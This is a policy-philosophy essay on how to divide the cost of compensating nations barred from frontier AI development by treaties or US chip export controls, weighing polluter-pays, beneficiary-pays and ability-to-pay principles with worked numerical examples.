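# Who should pay nations that give up frontier AI development: polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay

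## The restrictions, the countries they affect and the three principles

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build nearly all of these systems. Many researchers and some governments want limits on who may build them, because they fear that advanced systems could help people make weapons or escape human control. Such limits create restricted nations, which are countries that a treaty, another agreement or an export control keeps from developing frontier AI.

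A restricted nation may lose growth, industry or military strength by holding back, and it may think that others owe it compensation. Compensation is payment owed for a loss, whereas donors give aid according to need and negotiators offer inducements to win agreement. Governments have argued over similar debts in climate policy for more than thirty years, and philosophers have derived three rival principles from that argument for dividing the cost.

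### Why so few countries build frontier AI

Cost is one reason that few companies may be able to develop frontier models. Developers train a model by running a very long computation on thousands of specialised chips, and they measure the size of this training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as the earlier GPT-2. If that growth continued, Belfield estimated, the largest training run of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and a data center drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. On that view, international rules need to reach only five to ten companies.

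The other reason is the narrow supply of AI chips, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. Belfield locates the key steps in five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

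The gap between countries is shorter than these numbers suggest. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues think that if both countries stopped, the next country would reach the same point in a couple of years. They also cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the case for controlling chips. So a country with no frontier developer today may still have the prospect of one to give up.

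### Treaties that a nation signs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), have drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles. No member, including the United States and China, could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The cap is deliberately low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Members would also have to ban research that makes AI more capable in general, but medical and other narrow applications could continue.

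In exchange, members may own AI chips and run existing models on them, but any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a monitored facility. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join, along with security and access to AI infrastructure. The agreement is also backed by sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities, in both member and non-member states.

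The draft has few provisions on money. The members of the coalition's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, fund its regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the Council sets. None of the fifteen articles provides compensation to states for the development they give up. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues imagine "pooled resource mechanisms" that would let nations benefit from AI without running their own programmes, but they do not say who would fund them. In another appendix, they suggest that governments might compensate chip owners by buying their hardware outright or by subsidising electricity for those who move it to a monitored site. It would be unfair to read the lack of compensation for states as a deliberate refusal, because Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate their own.

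Finke starts from a similar cap on computation and asks when it should end. Finke imagines the members of NATO and China signing the agreement, and expects them to press other states to join because the danger affects everyone. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state may withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

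Finke also assumes that the signatories expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting rise in economic growth. Yet the recommended terms include no payment to any state for giving this up, even those that sign under pressure.

The length of a treaty will affect the size of any compensation. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration and suggest that the halt could last decades. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A country that gave up frontier AI for five years and could then return would bear a different loss.

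### Export controls imposed from outside

A country can also lose access to frontier AI without signing an agreement. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips. According to Belfield, the main aim was to limit what US adversaries, especially China, could buy or build. Allies that make chips or chip-making tools later joined the restrictions.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls and has just extended them with a new rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the main changes, one of which covers computing power rented over the internet. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies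 based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) said this was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing controls.

Under another change, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, none of which is an adversary of the United States. BIS cited the risk that chips sold there might be diverted to places where the controls forbid them. The risk is real. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. But the five countries bear a burden because of what other people might do with the chips. The burden also falls unevenly within them. Qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction, so an American cloud company in Malaysia may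 get chips without a licence while its Malaysian competitor has to wait for one.

A licence requirement is weaker than a ban because BIS can approve applications. Whether it makes Brazil or Thailand a restricted nation in the full sense depends on how often BIS approves them. BIS offered the affected countries no compensation when it announced the rule.

### Bargains modelled on the nuclear treaty

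The best-known case of states giving up a technology for something in return is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they may have civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Belfield proposes two institutions on this pattern. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that states and companies follow them, and promote "access and benefit-sharing", which includes help with skills and computing infrastructure, and joint projects that use AI for public goods. To put pressure on states to comply, a Secure Chips Agreement would let only those that the agency finds compliant import the most advanced chips in quantity. Each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years, so a state could not stockpile them and then leave the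 agreement.

A state that accepts Belfield's bargain gives up less than one that joins the treaty of Scher and colleagues, because it may still train frontier models under supervision if it has the money and meets the standards. Most countries could not afford the training run, so that permission is worth little to them by itself. The shared benefits would have to make up the difference, and Belfield describes them but doesn't say who would fund them. Critics have long attacked the nuclear treaty for dividing the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not, and Belfield expects that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent a chip agreement.

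Other proposals make similar offers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed those published since 2023 and found three inducements for states to sign: a joint international research effort, a share in AI resources and technologies, and trade. In the trade version, a state that wants certification must restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified states, so states that stay out lose trade. Some of the proposals would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a certain size. Every country would then give up its own frontier work in return for a share in the laboratory's results. Scholefield and colleagues think benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising of these offers, but they don't identify who would fund any of them. They also report a suggestion that leading AI states might like benefit-sharing because it could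 enlarge their share of the world market, which would make the benefit look much like a sale.

Belfield reports one offer with a sum attached, from Anne Bouverot, who headed the AI summit that France hosted. She called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Both would be aid, because neither would require recipients to give anything up.

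These proposals mostly offer access to chips, a market or a shared laboratory. Providing that access has a cost, but the access is hard to price and easy to withdraw. None of the proposals works out how the supplying countries should divide the cost among themselves.

### Three principles for dividing a cost

The polluter pays principle assigns costs to those who caused a problem, in proportion to their contribution. In *Compensation Duties*, the philosopher Mintz-Woo sums up the intuition as "You break it, you bought it." The idea came from economics, where a tax on pollution makes producers bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. *How to Enforce the Polluter-Pays Principle* (Pinto-Bazurco, 2022) traces how it entered law. The Council of Europe adopted a version for air pollution in 1968. In 1972 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly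 rich countries, recommended that polluters pay for the prevention and control measures that public authorities decide on. That recommendation did not cover compensation for victims, but Mintz-Woo, who dates the principle to a 1974 OECD document, includes compensation in it. The European Community wrote the principle into its treaties in 1986, and the 1992 Rio Declaration adopted it in softer language. Applied to AI, the principle would charge the states or companies whose work made restrictions necessary.

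The climate treaties do not mention polluter pays. The 1992 United Nations climate convention relies instead on "common but differentiated responsibilities". All states share a duty to protect the climate, but how much each owes depends on its part in the problem and its means, and developed countries should lead. The convention does not specify how much weight each factor should get, which helped governments to sign it and has kept them arguing since. Pinto-Bazurco adds that polluter pays concerns reparation by the particular party that did the damage, whereas the convention's formula divides responsibilities among states.

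Beneficiary pays puts the cost on those who gain from the activity or arrangement that caused the loss, even if they did nothing wrong. It comes from moral philosophy and has no comparable history in law. Mintz-Woo presents it as a reply to difficulties with polluter pays, such as the fact that many past emitters are dead. Their gains have passed to others and can be traced. In the climate literature, these gains usually come from an injustice. With AI, the gains include the profits of the countries that carry on building and the safety that everyone enjoys when others hold back. The safety gain involves no obvious wrong.

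Ability to pay puts the cost on those who can best afford it, whatever their part in the problem. Mintz-Woo calls this principle forward-looking because it depends on who is well placed to deal with a burden now, regardless of history. He describes it as a backstop for cases in which the other two principles fail. Income tax follows the same idea. Applied to AI, the principle would require a rich country to pay even if it had never trained a frontier model.

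The choice among these principles changes who pays. Norway is wealthy and has no frontier developer, so it would owe almost nothing under polluter pays but a good deal under ability to pay. China is among the leading builders of frontier AI and also the main target of American export controls, so it might plausibly both owe compensation and be owed it. If a restricted nation has a sound claim and the sum has been worked out, who should pay, and what share should each payer carry?

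## What a nation that gives up frontier AI is owed

Most writing on payments to countries without frontier AI uses the term benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. It identifies three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some people want growth in low- and middle-income countries. Some want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves, which the paper calls technological self-determination. Others, mostly in the leading AI states, want allies, export markets or signatures on a safety agreement.

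This list does not include compensation for a loss. Growth and self-determination are reasons for aid, because they concern what the recipient lacks, and the strategic motives are reasons for inducement. Dennis and colleagues describe a "Grand Bargain", similar to the nuclear one, in which leading states share AI only with countries that join a safety agreement. They also suggest that leading states could promise other countries part of their AI windfall, so that a country would gain more by cutting its own AI investment than by joining a risky race. That comes close to paying a nation to give up frontier AI, but the payment would depend on how much it takes to make the nation stop, which may be far more or far less than the nation loses.

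Suppose the United States gives another country $1 billion of cloud computing. If this is aid, it should end once the recipient is rich. If it is an inducement, the United States needn't pay when the other country would have signed anyway or can be forced to comply. If it is compensation, the United States owes it even in those cases, and a nation that never agreed to a restriction has at least as good a claim as one that did. Brazil and Thailand now need American licences for advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security didn't need to offer them an inducement, but the United States may still owe them compensation.

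Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three things that leading states could share: the resources for developing AI (such as chips, data and training), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Compensating a nation with chips partly undoes the restriction, so the nations under the tightest restrictions would get the fewest. Access makes up for what a country would have gained by using AI, but not for the profits or independence it would have gained by building it. Money can cover any loss. Dennis and colleagues note that recipients can spend it as they choose, but doubt that companies with duties to shareholders would give much voluntarily.

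Whether anyone owes such payments depends on the basis of the claim. The political theorist Chris Armstrong has examined three possible bases in work on countries that must leave forests standing or oil in the ground. He does not discuss AI, so applying his arguments to it is an inference, and some of them apply better than others.

### Thwarted expectations

In *Decarbonisation and World Poverty*, Armstrong imagines a government that promises to build a highway to a small town, Eastville, in five years. People buy houses and open businesses there. After four and a half years, the government decides to build the road in the opposite direction. Many philosophers think the government owes those people something, because it encouraged plans that it then disrupted. Oil exporters could make a similar complaint about climate policy, and Nigeria, Venezuela and several Gulf states have asked for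 compensation. Armstrong accepts the principle but raises three objections to applying it to oil.

One reason to doubt oil states' claim to compensation is that no public authority encouraged them to expect that they could keep drilling. If a man in a bar suggests that a road is coming and you open a shop because of that, he owes you nothing when the road goes elsewhere. A claim arises when a public authority has knowingly given people a reason to rely on an expectation, and no world government told oil states that they could drill forever. Armstrong considers some possible substitutes for such an assurance, such as World Bank loans for oil projects and the legal doctrine that states have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and concedes that someone might build an argument from them.

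Nations that hoped to build frontier AI have even less to support a claim. Permanent sovereignty over natural resources has no obvious counterpart in international law for training large models. The closest parallel to Eastville may be a data center in Malaysia or Brazil whose owner invested while American chips were on open sale and found in November 2026 that the next shipment needed a licence. But the United States was a supplier to that owner, and selling chips to someone does not commit the seller to keep selling them. The owner would have a better case against its own government if that government had urged it to invest and then signed a treaty that made the investment useless.

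Armstrong gives more weight to the objection that the expected activity is unjust. A thief has no claim to compensation when the police stop him, and neither does a farmer whom the law stops from dumping effluent into a river, even though the farmer was producing something useful. Armstrong considers oil states similar to the farmer, because oil production at its present scale will do severe harm. The philosopher Alexander Brown disagrees, arguing that it only matters that a government created the expectation, and that even an expectation the government rightly disappoints keeps a "residue" of legitimacy. Armstrong replies with the example of a government that tells its citizens they may damage the property of a religious minority. If it later withdraws the permission, it may owe something to the minority, but hardly to the would-be vandals. He does accept that people who invested before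 anyone could foresee the harm may have a good claim.

For AI, the strength of this objection depends on a disputed fact. If frontier AI endangers everyone no matter who builds it, as Scher and colleagues believe, then no nation's expectation of building it carries weight, including those of the United States and China. If some developers can build it safely under supervision, as Belfield's proposal assumes, then a restricted nation's plans were not unjust, and it has to stop only because others developed frontier AI first or do not trust it. The exception for unforeseen harm will help few latecomers. Finke points out that many leading AI figures in both the United States and China have signed a 2023 statement that puts the risk on a level with nuclear war, and a government that started its programme afterwards can't easily claim it wasn't warned.

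The remaining objection is that there is no clear baseline for measuring the loss. An oil state could be compensated for the money it spent on wells or for the value of its oil. That value could be based on proven reserves, which favours established producers, or on likely reserves, which nobody can count. It could also be based on today's price or the price in twenty years. Armstrong argues that market prices are too high a measure anyway, because they leave out the damage that the oil does. All of this applies to AI, whose prices don't include the risk of catastrophe either. AI is also harder to value because, unlike the oil, the systems a nation gives up don't exist yet.

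Thwarted expectations can therefore justify at most a modest payment, a refund to people who spent money in good faith on AI facilities that a restriction has made useless. This is similar to buying chips from their owners, as Scher and colleagues suggest. The refund would not compensate a nation for the industry it might have had.

### Sharing the cost of a common good

Armstrong's *Fairness, Free-Riding and Rainforest Protection* (2016) offers a more promising argument, based on the principle of fairness that the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls made prominent in debates about cooperation within a state. Under this principle, those who use a shared good that others bear costs to provide should carry a fair share of those costs, as long as the good is worth its cost.

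In Armstrong's Poisoned Lake example, two countries fish the same lake. Country A discovers a geyser on its side that will soon kill all the fish with methane, and it has to buy an expensive concrete cap. Country B can refuse to contribute, knowing that A will buy the cap anyway, but Armstrong thinks this would be unjust. The injustice is plainer if the fishing itself disturbed the geyser, so that a larger catch means a larger cap, because B is then adding to the cost it refuses to share.

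His other example is Arborea, a country whose surest way to grow richer is to cut down its rainforest. Everyone needs the forest to keep absorbing carbon dioxide. Arborea can't choose whose emissions the trees absorb, and the amount of forest it must keep depends on the whole world's emissions, so outsiders who emit more make protection more costly for Arborea. If they pay nothing, they are free-riding. The costs they should share include opportunity costs, meaning the gains Arborea gives up by not taking its best alternative.

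Critics have tried to narrow the principle of fairness, and two of their objections concern the people who benefit. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a classic defence of the minimal state, argues that nobody may simply give people a benefit and then demand payment. One of his examples is a person who throws books into your house and sends you a bill. The philosopher John Simmons argues, more precisely, that people owe a contribution only if they accepted the benefit knowingly and willingly.

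Armstrong answers that a working climate, unlike a book, is a necessity, and that people who use a necessity without making their own arrangements for it can't excuse themselves by saying they never asked for it. Someone who has already paid to offset their emissions has met their duty to pay. As for knowledge, he separates having a duty to pay from being to blame for not paying. A person who sincerely doesn't know what the forest costs may be blameless, but their emissions still impose a cost on Arborea.

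Some critics also object that people who provide a good have a claim only if they meant to benefit others. This matters for AI because a nation under export controls doesn't intend to benefit anyone. Armstrong imagines ten people who will die unless ten units of food survive a meteor storm. Each of them owns enough plants to produce all ten units, and the fair plan is for each to shelter one. But nine of them notice that the tenth is asleep and go back to bed, knowing that he will have to shelter all ten units when he wakes. He does so angrily, with no wish to help the others. Armstrong argues that they still owe him their shares.

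These replies are hard to carry over to AI. Armstrong distinguishes pure public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, from collective goods, which people use up. Forests' capacity to absorb carbon is a collective good, and his replies to Simmons rely on this. For pure public goods, he leaves open whether ignorance or unwillingness cancels the duty to pay. Safety from an AI catastrophe looks like a pure public good, since the restricted nations have done something valuable for the world but bear no extra burden when one more person benefits from it.

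The margin for safe development may be different. Suppose, for illustration, that each frontier developer adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of disaster, and that the world could tolerate three points. Three developers would use up the margin, and a fourth country would have to hold back because the other three had not. On these assumptions, the developers are in the same position toward the fourth country as emitters are toward Arborea, and they can't avoid paying by saying that they never asked it to stop.

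Nozick imagined a case with the same structure, in which many people enforce their own rights by slightly unreliable methods and are a menace only in combination. He held that no person or group is entitled to choose which of them may continue, though they might all agree to distribute a limited number of permits by lot, perhaps with a right to sell them. The leading AI developers hold their places at the frontier because they arrived early. If states had instead distributed those places by lot, with a right to sell, a nation that drew a place and sold it would have been paid for it, and nobody would need a theory of compensation.

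Nobody has measured how risk grows with the number of developers, but it might grow faster than the number does. Dennis and colleagues report a worry that developers in a crowded field would cut back on safety testing for fear of losing customers to less careful rivals. But if even one developer is too many, the margin is zero and the leaders should stop as well. Under a complete halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, no one uses up a margin, and every member holds back and gains safety. Members could then complain only that some carry more of the burden than others. The principle of fairness therefore gives restricted nations their best claim where a few countries keep building, as they do under export controls or under a licensing scheme that in practice only the rich can use.

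The principle also limits who has to pay. Armstrong compares it to a rule that tram riders should buy tickets, which doesn't charge people who merely enjoy the quieter streets. For AI, those who use up the margin would pay, and people who are simply safer would owe nothing under this principle.

### Paying people not to do wrong

If building another frontier system would endanger the world, a nation ought not to build one, and paying the nation to refrain looks like paying a hostage-taker. Critics made the same objection to Ecuador's offer to leave oil under a national park in return for money. Armstrong grants that Arborea has a duty to keep its forest, but denies that it therefore has a duty to bear the cost.

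He imagines a village that suffers from wildfires and can put them out only with water from a deep well. Drawing the water takes great strength, so the village appoints its ten strongest members to take turns staying nearby. One of them lives far away and has to spend $10 on travel. Another misses a chance to collect $10 that was due to her. Both have a duty to serve, but the village should still cover what it costs them, whether they spent the money or missed out on it. Nobody would reimburse a vandal for the hours spent on court-ordered community work, because the vandal's duty comes from wrongdoing, whereas the villagers were chosen for their strength.

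Most restricted nations are more like the villagers than the vandal. The American rule covers Thailand because its position and trade mean someone might smuggle chips out of it, not as a punishment. A government that had deceived inspectors or built weapons with AI would be closer to the vandal. The analogy is imperfect, because the village picks people for their strength and the world mostly restricts countries for being late to develop AI, but neither is an offence.

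Nozick rejects the principle of fairness, but he also gives an argument for compensation. He considers a person with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and being unable to drive is a serious disadvantage in a car-dependent society. Nozick concludes that those who gain safety from the ban must make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. He argues that we may have a right to forbid something only on condition that we compensate the people disadvantaged. This is his answer to the objection that we either have a right to forbid it and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop forbidding it.

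Nozick would compensate people only for being worse off than in the normal situation, not for everything they lose. A manufacturer whom the law bars from a dangerous but very profitable process has other ways to make money, so the neighbours owe him nothing. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, infers that the measure must be objective, because on Nozick's theory a person who loves hunting down wrongdoers gets nothing for the lost thrill once the state takes over the job. Training frontier models is not a normal activity of nations, and only a few host companies that do it. On this view a restricted nation has no claim to a builder's profits, and presumably none for lost prestige. Using AI, however, may become as ordinary as driving. The equivalent of a barred driver's taxi fares would then be reliable access to other countries' models at a price the nation can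 afford.

Nozick's account also helps with the accusation of hostage-taking. If your neighbour plans an ugly building only so that you will pay him to stop, paying him leaves you no better off than if he didn't exist, and Handfield reads Nozick as saying that you owe him nothing. If he has other reasons to build, he may charge for what he gives up. Similarly, an author who leaves your secret out of a book may ask for the lost royalties, but not for the most you would pay to keep it quiet. By this test, a nation with a genuine AI programme could recover what it loses by stopping, but could not claim a share of the value of a safer world.

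It is hard to tell a real programme from a bluff. Daley and Llavero Pasquina (2025) warn in *Paying the Piper* that if states pay for oil to stay in the ground, owners will look for more of it, and that as the world runs out of room for emissions, owners will be able to demand a ransom for leaving their reserves untouched. Paying countries to give up frontier AI would similarly reward them for announcing a national model. One remedy is to count only the chips, staff and plans that a country had on a set date before anyone proposed paying, although that would favour countries that had already started.

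### The right to development

Armstrong ultimately prefers to base oil states' claims on need. The United Nations proclaimed a right to development in 1986 and reaffirmed it in 1993. According to *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025), the right also appears in Article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but its standing in international law is more contested than that of cultural rights. Armstrong reads this right narrowly. Development matters because it helps individuals escape poverty or disadvantage, it must be sustainable, and there is no right to grow richer without end. Rich oil exporters, some of which have large investment funds to live on, therefore have no claim, but poor ones do, because a ban on drilling may close their only route out of poverty.

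Armstrong calls what they receive assistance, not compensation. In this report's terms it is aid, because it depends on need, but richer countries have a duty of justice to give it.

Frontier AI is not a route out of poverty in the way that oil can be. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation for a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027, and a poor country with that much money would have many better uses for it. They also worry that AI could take over the labour-intensive work in which many poor countries now have an advantage, and that people there could not afford the tools. In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of the average person's income in a low-income country. The right to development therefore supports cheap access to AI and help in building other industries.

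On this view, restraint as such would not entitle a nation to payment. Armstrong insists that poor countries without oil have as strong a claim as poor countries with it. Likewise, a poor country that never had any prospect of building frontier AI would have as strong a claim as an equally poor country that gave up such a prospect. A restriction adds to a country's claim only where it closes off something the country was relying on, as chip controls might if a poor country had planned its growth around hosting data centers.

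Armstrong also doubts that cash is the best remedy. He would rather cut rich countries' tariffs and loosen their intellectual property rules, since this would help all poor countries, would not leave them dependent on donors, and would avoid the need to calculate what each is owed. Muttitt and Kartha (2020), in *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction*, add a reason to be cautious about money, which is that major oil producers have not generally moved into other industries any faster when they had more revenue to spend on it. For AI, looser intellectual property rules would conflict with the purpose of the restrictions because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, recalling a capable model may be practically impossible once developers have distributed it widely. Older models, and narrow ones for medicine or farming, would be easier to share.

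### Measuring the loss

Most restricted nations would never have built frontier AI. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places outside the United States and China where companies were trying to catch up. Nearly every other nation loses a small chance of a large gain, which is usually valued by multiplying the chance by the gain.

Suppose country A is rich and has 10 million people, and without a restriction it would have a 5 percent chance of becoming a frontier developer. Country B is poor and has 50 million people, and its chance would be 0.1 percent. If either would gain $40 billion a year by succeeding, A's expected loss is 5 percent of $40 billion, which is $2 billion a year or $200 per person. B's is $40 million a year, or 80 cents per person.

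The chances depend on wealth, chips and universities, so any scheme that pays for lost chances will pay richer nations more. The imbalance grows if the leaders stop too. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would give up something they were almost certain to have, and on this measure each would be owed close to $40 billion a year, twenty times as much as A. Daley and Llavero Pasquina find the same perverse result in payments for unburned fuel. The seven largest holders of "carbon bombs", reserves that could each release more than a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, are China, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Australia, Canada and Qatar.

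Estimates of this kind are also easy to inflate, but their total can be checked. If the market had room for only two more frontier developers, the restricted nations' chances of filling those places couldn't add up to more than two, and their claims couldn't add up to more than $80 billion a year. Twenty nations that each claimed a 20 percent chance would be claiming four places. A nation's loss also depends on how long and how tight the restriction is. Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under a cap on computation, so a nation with good engineers loses only part of its prospects.

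A need-based measure starts from what people lack. Muttitt and Kartha propose something similar for coal, based on how large the adjustment is and how well a country can absorb it. Germany's 15,000 coal miners are 0.03 percent of its workforce, and China's 5.2 million are 0.6 percent. If both countries could move the same share of their workforce out of coal each year, China would need twenty times as long. The method doesn't transfer directly to AI, because most restricted nations have no frontier AI industry to close. But one could estimate the cost of giving people AI they can't afford. People in Country A can pay for their own subscriptions, but subscriptions for one person in ten in Country B would cost $1.2 billion a year at the January 2025 price, thirty times the country's expected loss.

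| | Country A (rich, 10 million people) | Country B (poor, 50 million people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of building frontier AI | 5% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per year | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Expected loss per person | $200 | $0.80 |
| Expected loss after subtracting gains from using others' models | $1.25 billion | $39 million |
| Need: subscriptions for one person in ten | nothing | $1.2 billion |

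The fourth row allows for the fact that a country without its own frontier developer can still use other people's models. Let *p* be the chance of becoming a builder, *G* the yearly gain from being one, *U* the yearly gain from using others' models if there were no restriction, and *V* the gain from using them under the restriction. The expected loss is then

*p* × (*G* − *U*) + (*U* − *V*).

Suppose *U* is $15 billion for A and $1 billion for B. If the restriction doesn't affect their access, *U* and *V* are equal and the second part of the sum is zero. A then loses 5 percent of $25 billion, and B loses 0.1 percent of $39 billion.

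Suppose the restriction also takes away a fifth of what each country gains from using AI, perhaps because it raises prices or delays chips for local data centers. A loses a further $3 billion and B a further $200 million. In both countries this is more than the loss from giving up the chance to build frontier AI, and in B it is about five times as much. For most restricted nations, then, secure access to AI is worth more than any payment for the industry they might have had. A payer who wants to subtract the value of access from what it owes should first make sure the access is dependable. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could withdraw benefits that others had come to rely on, or use them to extract concessions. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and a few other countries. If the restriction creates a one-in-five chance that a supplier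 will cut a country off, it does as much expected damage as the certain loss of a fifth of the country's gains from using AI.

The safety a country gains should also be subtracted from its claim, and could cancel it. Suppose Country A produces $500 billion a year, and the restrictions cut by half a percentage point the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would destroy its economy. That is worth $2.5 billion a year to A in output alone, twice its loss of $1.25 billion. A is better off with the restrictions, so it may seem that nobody owes it anything.

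But the sleeper in Armstrong's manna example is also better off for having sheltered the plants, since otherwise he would have starved, and he bears no more than he would if he were the only person in the world. Armstrong thinks this second fact is misleading, and that we should compare the sleeper's burden with the one he would have borne if all ten had done their part. On that comparison, A should bear its fair share of the cost of making the world safer, and the others should bear the rest. If A's fair share were half a percent, it would bear about $6 million of its own $1.25 billion loss, plus half a percent of every other restricted nation's loss.

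## Polluter pays: charging those who created the danger

If Country A should bear only a small part of its own loss, the obvious people to charge for the rest are those who made the restriction necessary. The political theorist Caney (2005) examined the same answer for climate change in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*. He concluded that polluters should pay, but that charging them cannot cover the full cost.

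Caney describes two kinds of burden from climate change and asks who should bear them. Some people forgo the benefits of activities that would add to the problem, and others spend money on coping with its effects, for instance on sea defences or malaria drugs. A restricted nation also forgoes benefits, so on Caney's account polluter pays can apply to its loss even though no AI system has damaged anything there.

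### What counts as pollution

In frontier AI, the closest equivalent to pollution is the added risk of catastrophe to other people. Under the OECD's original rule, polluters pay to prevent their own pollution, so a factory that must fit a filter buys the filter. By the same logic, a restricted nation that would have added to the risk should bear the cost of holding back, and nobody owes it compensation.

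Caney argues that the polluter pays principle is incomplete without an account of what each party is entitled to emit, because only those who exceed their entitlement owe anything. If a country has to stay below its quota because others have exceeded theirs, it has a claim against them.

Nobody has set quotas for frontier AI, and the choice of quota changes the shares. In the earlier illustration, each developer adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of disaster and the world could tolerate three. Suppose two American companies and one Chinese company use up all three points. If each country paid in proportion to the risk it added, the United States would pay 67 percent and China 33 percent. If each instead paid in proportion to its excess over a quota matching its share of the world's population, about 4 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China, the American quota would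 be 0.12 points and the Chinese one 0.51. The United States would then be 1.88 points over and China 0.49, so the United States would pay 79 percent and China 21 percent. If no risk is tolerable, every quota is zero and the shares return to 67 and 33 percent.

Population is only one possible basis for a quota. Caney leaves open what a fair quota of greenhouse gas emissions would be, though he thinks the poorest should have a larger one. A quota for AI is harder to defend, since nobody needs to train a frontier model the way people need to cook and keep warm.

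Caney also distinguishes a micro-version of the principle, in which one actor pays for the effects of a particular act, from a macro-version, in which everyone who contributed to a problem pays in proportion to their contribution. He thinks climate change needs the macro-version because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. AI needs it too, because no single training run caused the United States to require licences for chips bound for Thailand.

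### Who the polluter is

The most obvious candidates to pay are the companies now building frontier AI and the states that host them, because they create the danger that the restrictions are meant to contain. But if they all stopped, as they would under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, there would be no current polluter to charge, even though the restricted nations would still be giving up frontier development.

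Armstrong's argument about oil suggests charging those who built frontier AI earlier. Since the late 1980s, when the causes of climate change became widely known, some countries have extracted far more than their share of fossil fuel. Armstrong argues that they have made it necessary for poor countries to leave their own reserves in the ground, and so bear at least some responsibility for those countries' limited prospects. For this to hold, the heavy extractors must have known about the likely limits and had alternatives that would not have left them in poverty. The argument fits best where they raced to extract as much of the remaining fuel as they could.

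If we extend the argument to AI, the leading AI states easily meet Armstrong's conditions, since they are not poor and their developers have talked about the danger for years. It is less clear that they have used anything up. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so emissions from oil that a country extracted in 1995 still take up room today. A training run ends, and if the developer then closed its laboratory and deleted its models, its point of yearly risk would go with them. A latecomer could take its place.

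Knowledge does last. As developers learn to reach a given level of ability with less computation, a cap on computation has to fall to keep the world safe, which leaves latecomers with less room. Some of that progress comes from methods and models that developers released to everyone. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil suggests that Meta's release of Llama 3.1 plausibly helped other developers catch up with the leaders, and that releases like this could push the leaders to bring out new products carelessly. On this reading, early builders owe something for having made dangerous AI cheaper to build, not simply for being first. Awkwardly, the most open developers may then owe the most, even though researchers in poorer countries have been among those who gained from the openness.

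A government that imposes export controls could also count as a polluter. If a Thai company can't get chips, the immediate cause is a decision in Washington. Armstrong offers some support for this view, saying that those who keep others from trading on fair terms may owe part of their help to those people in particular.

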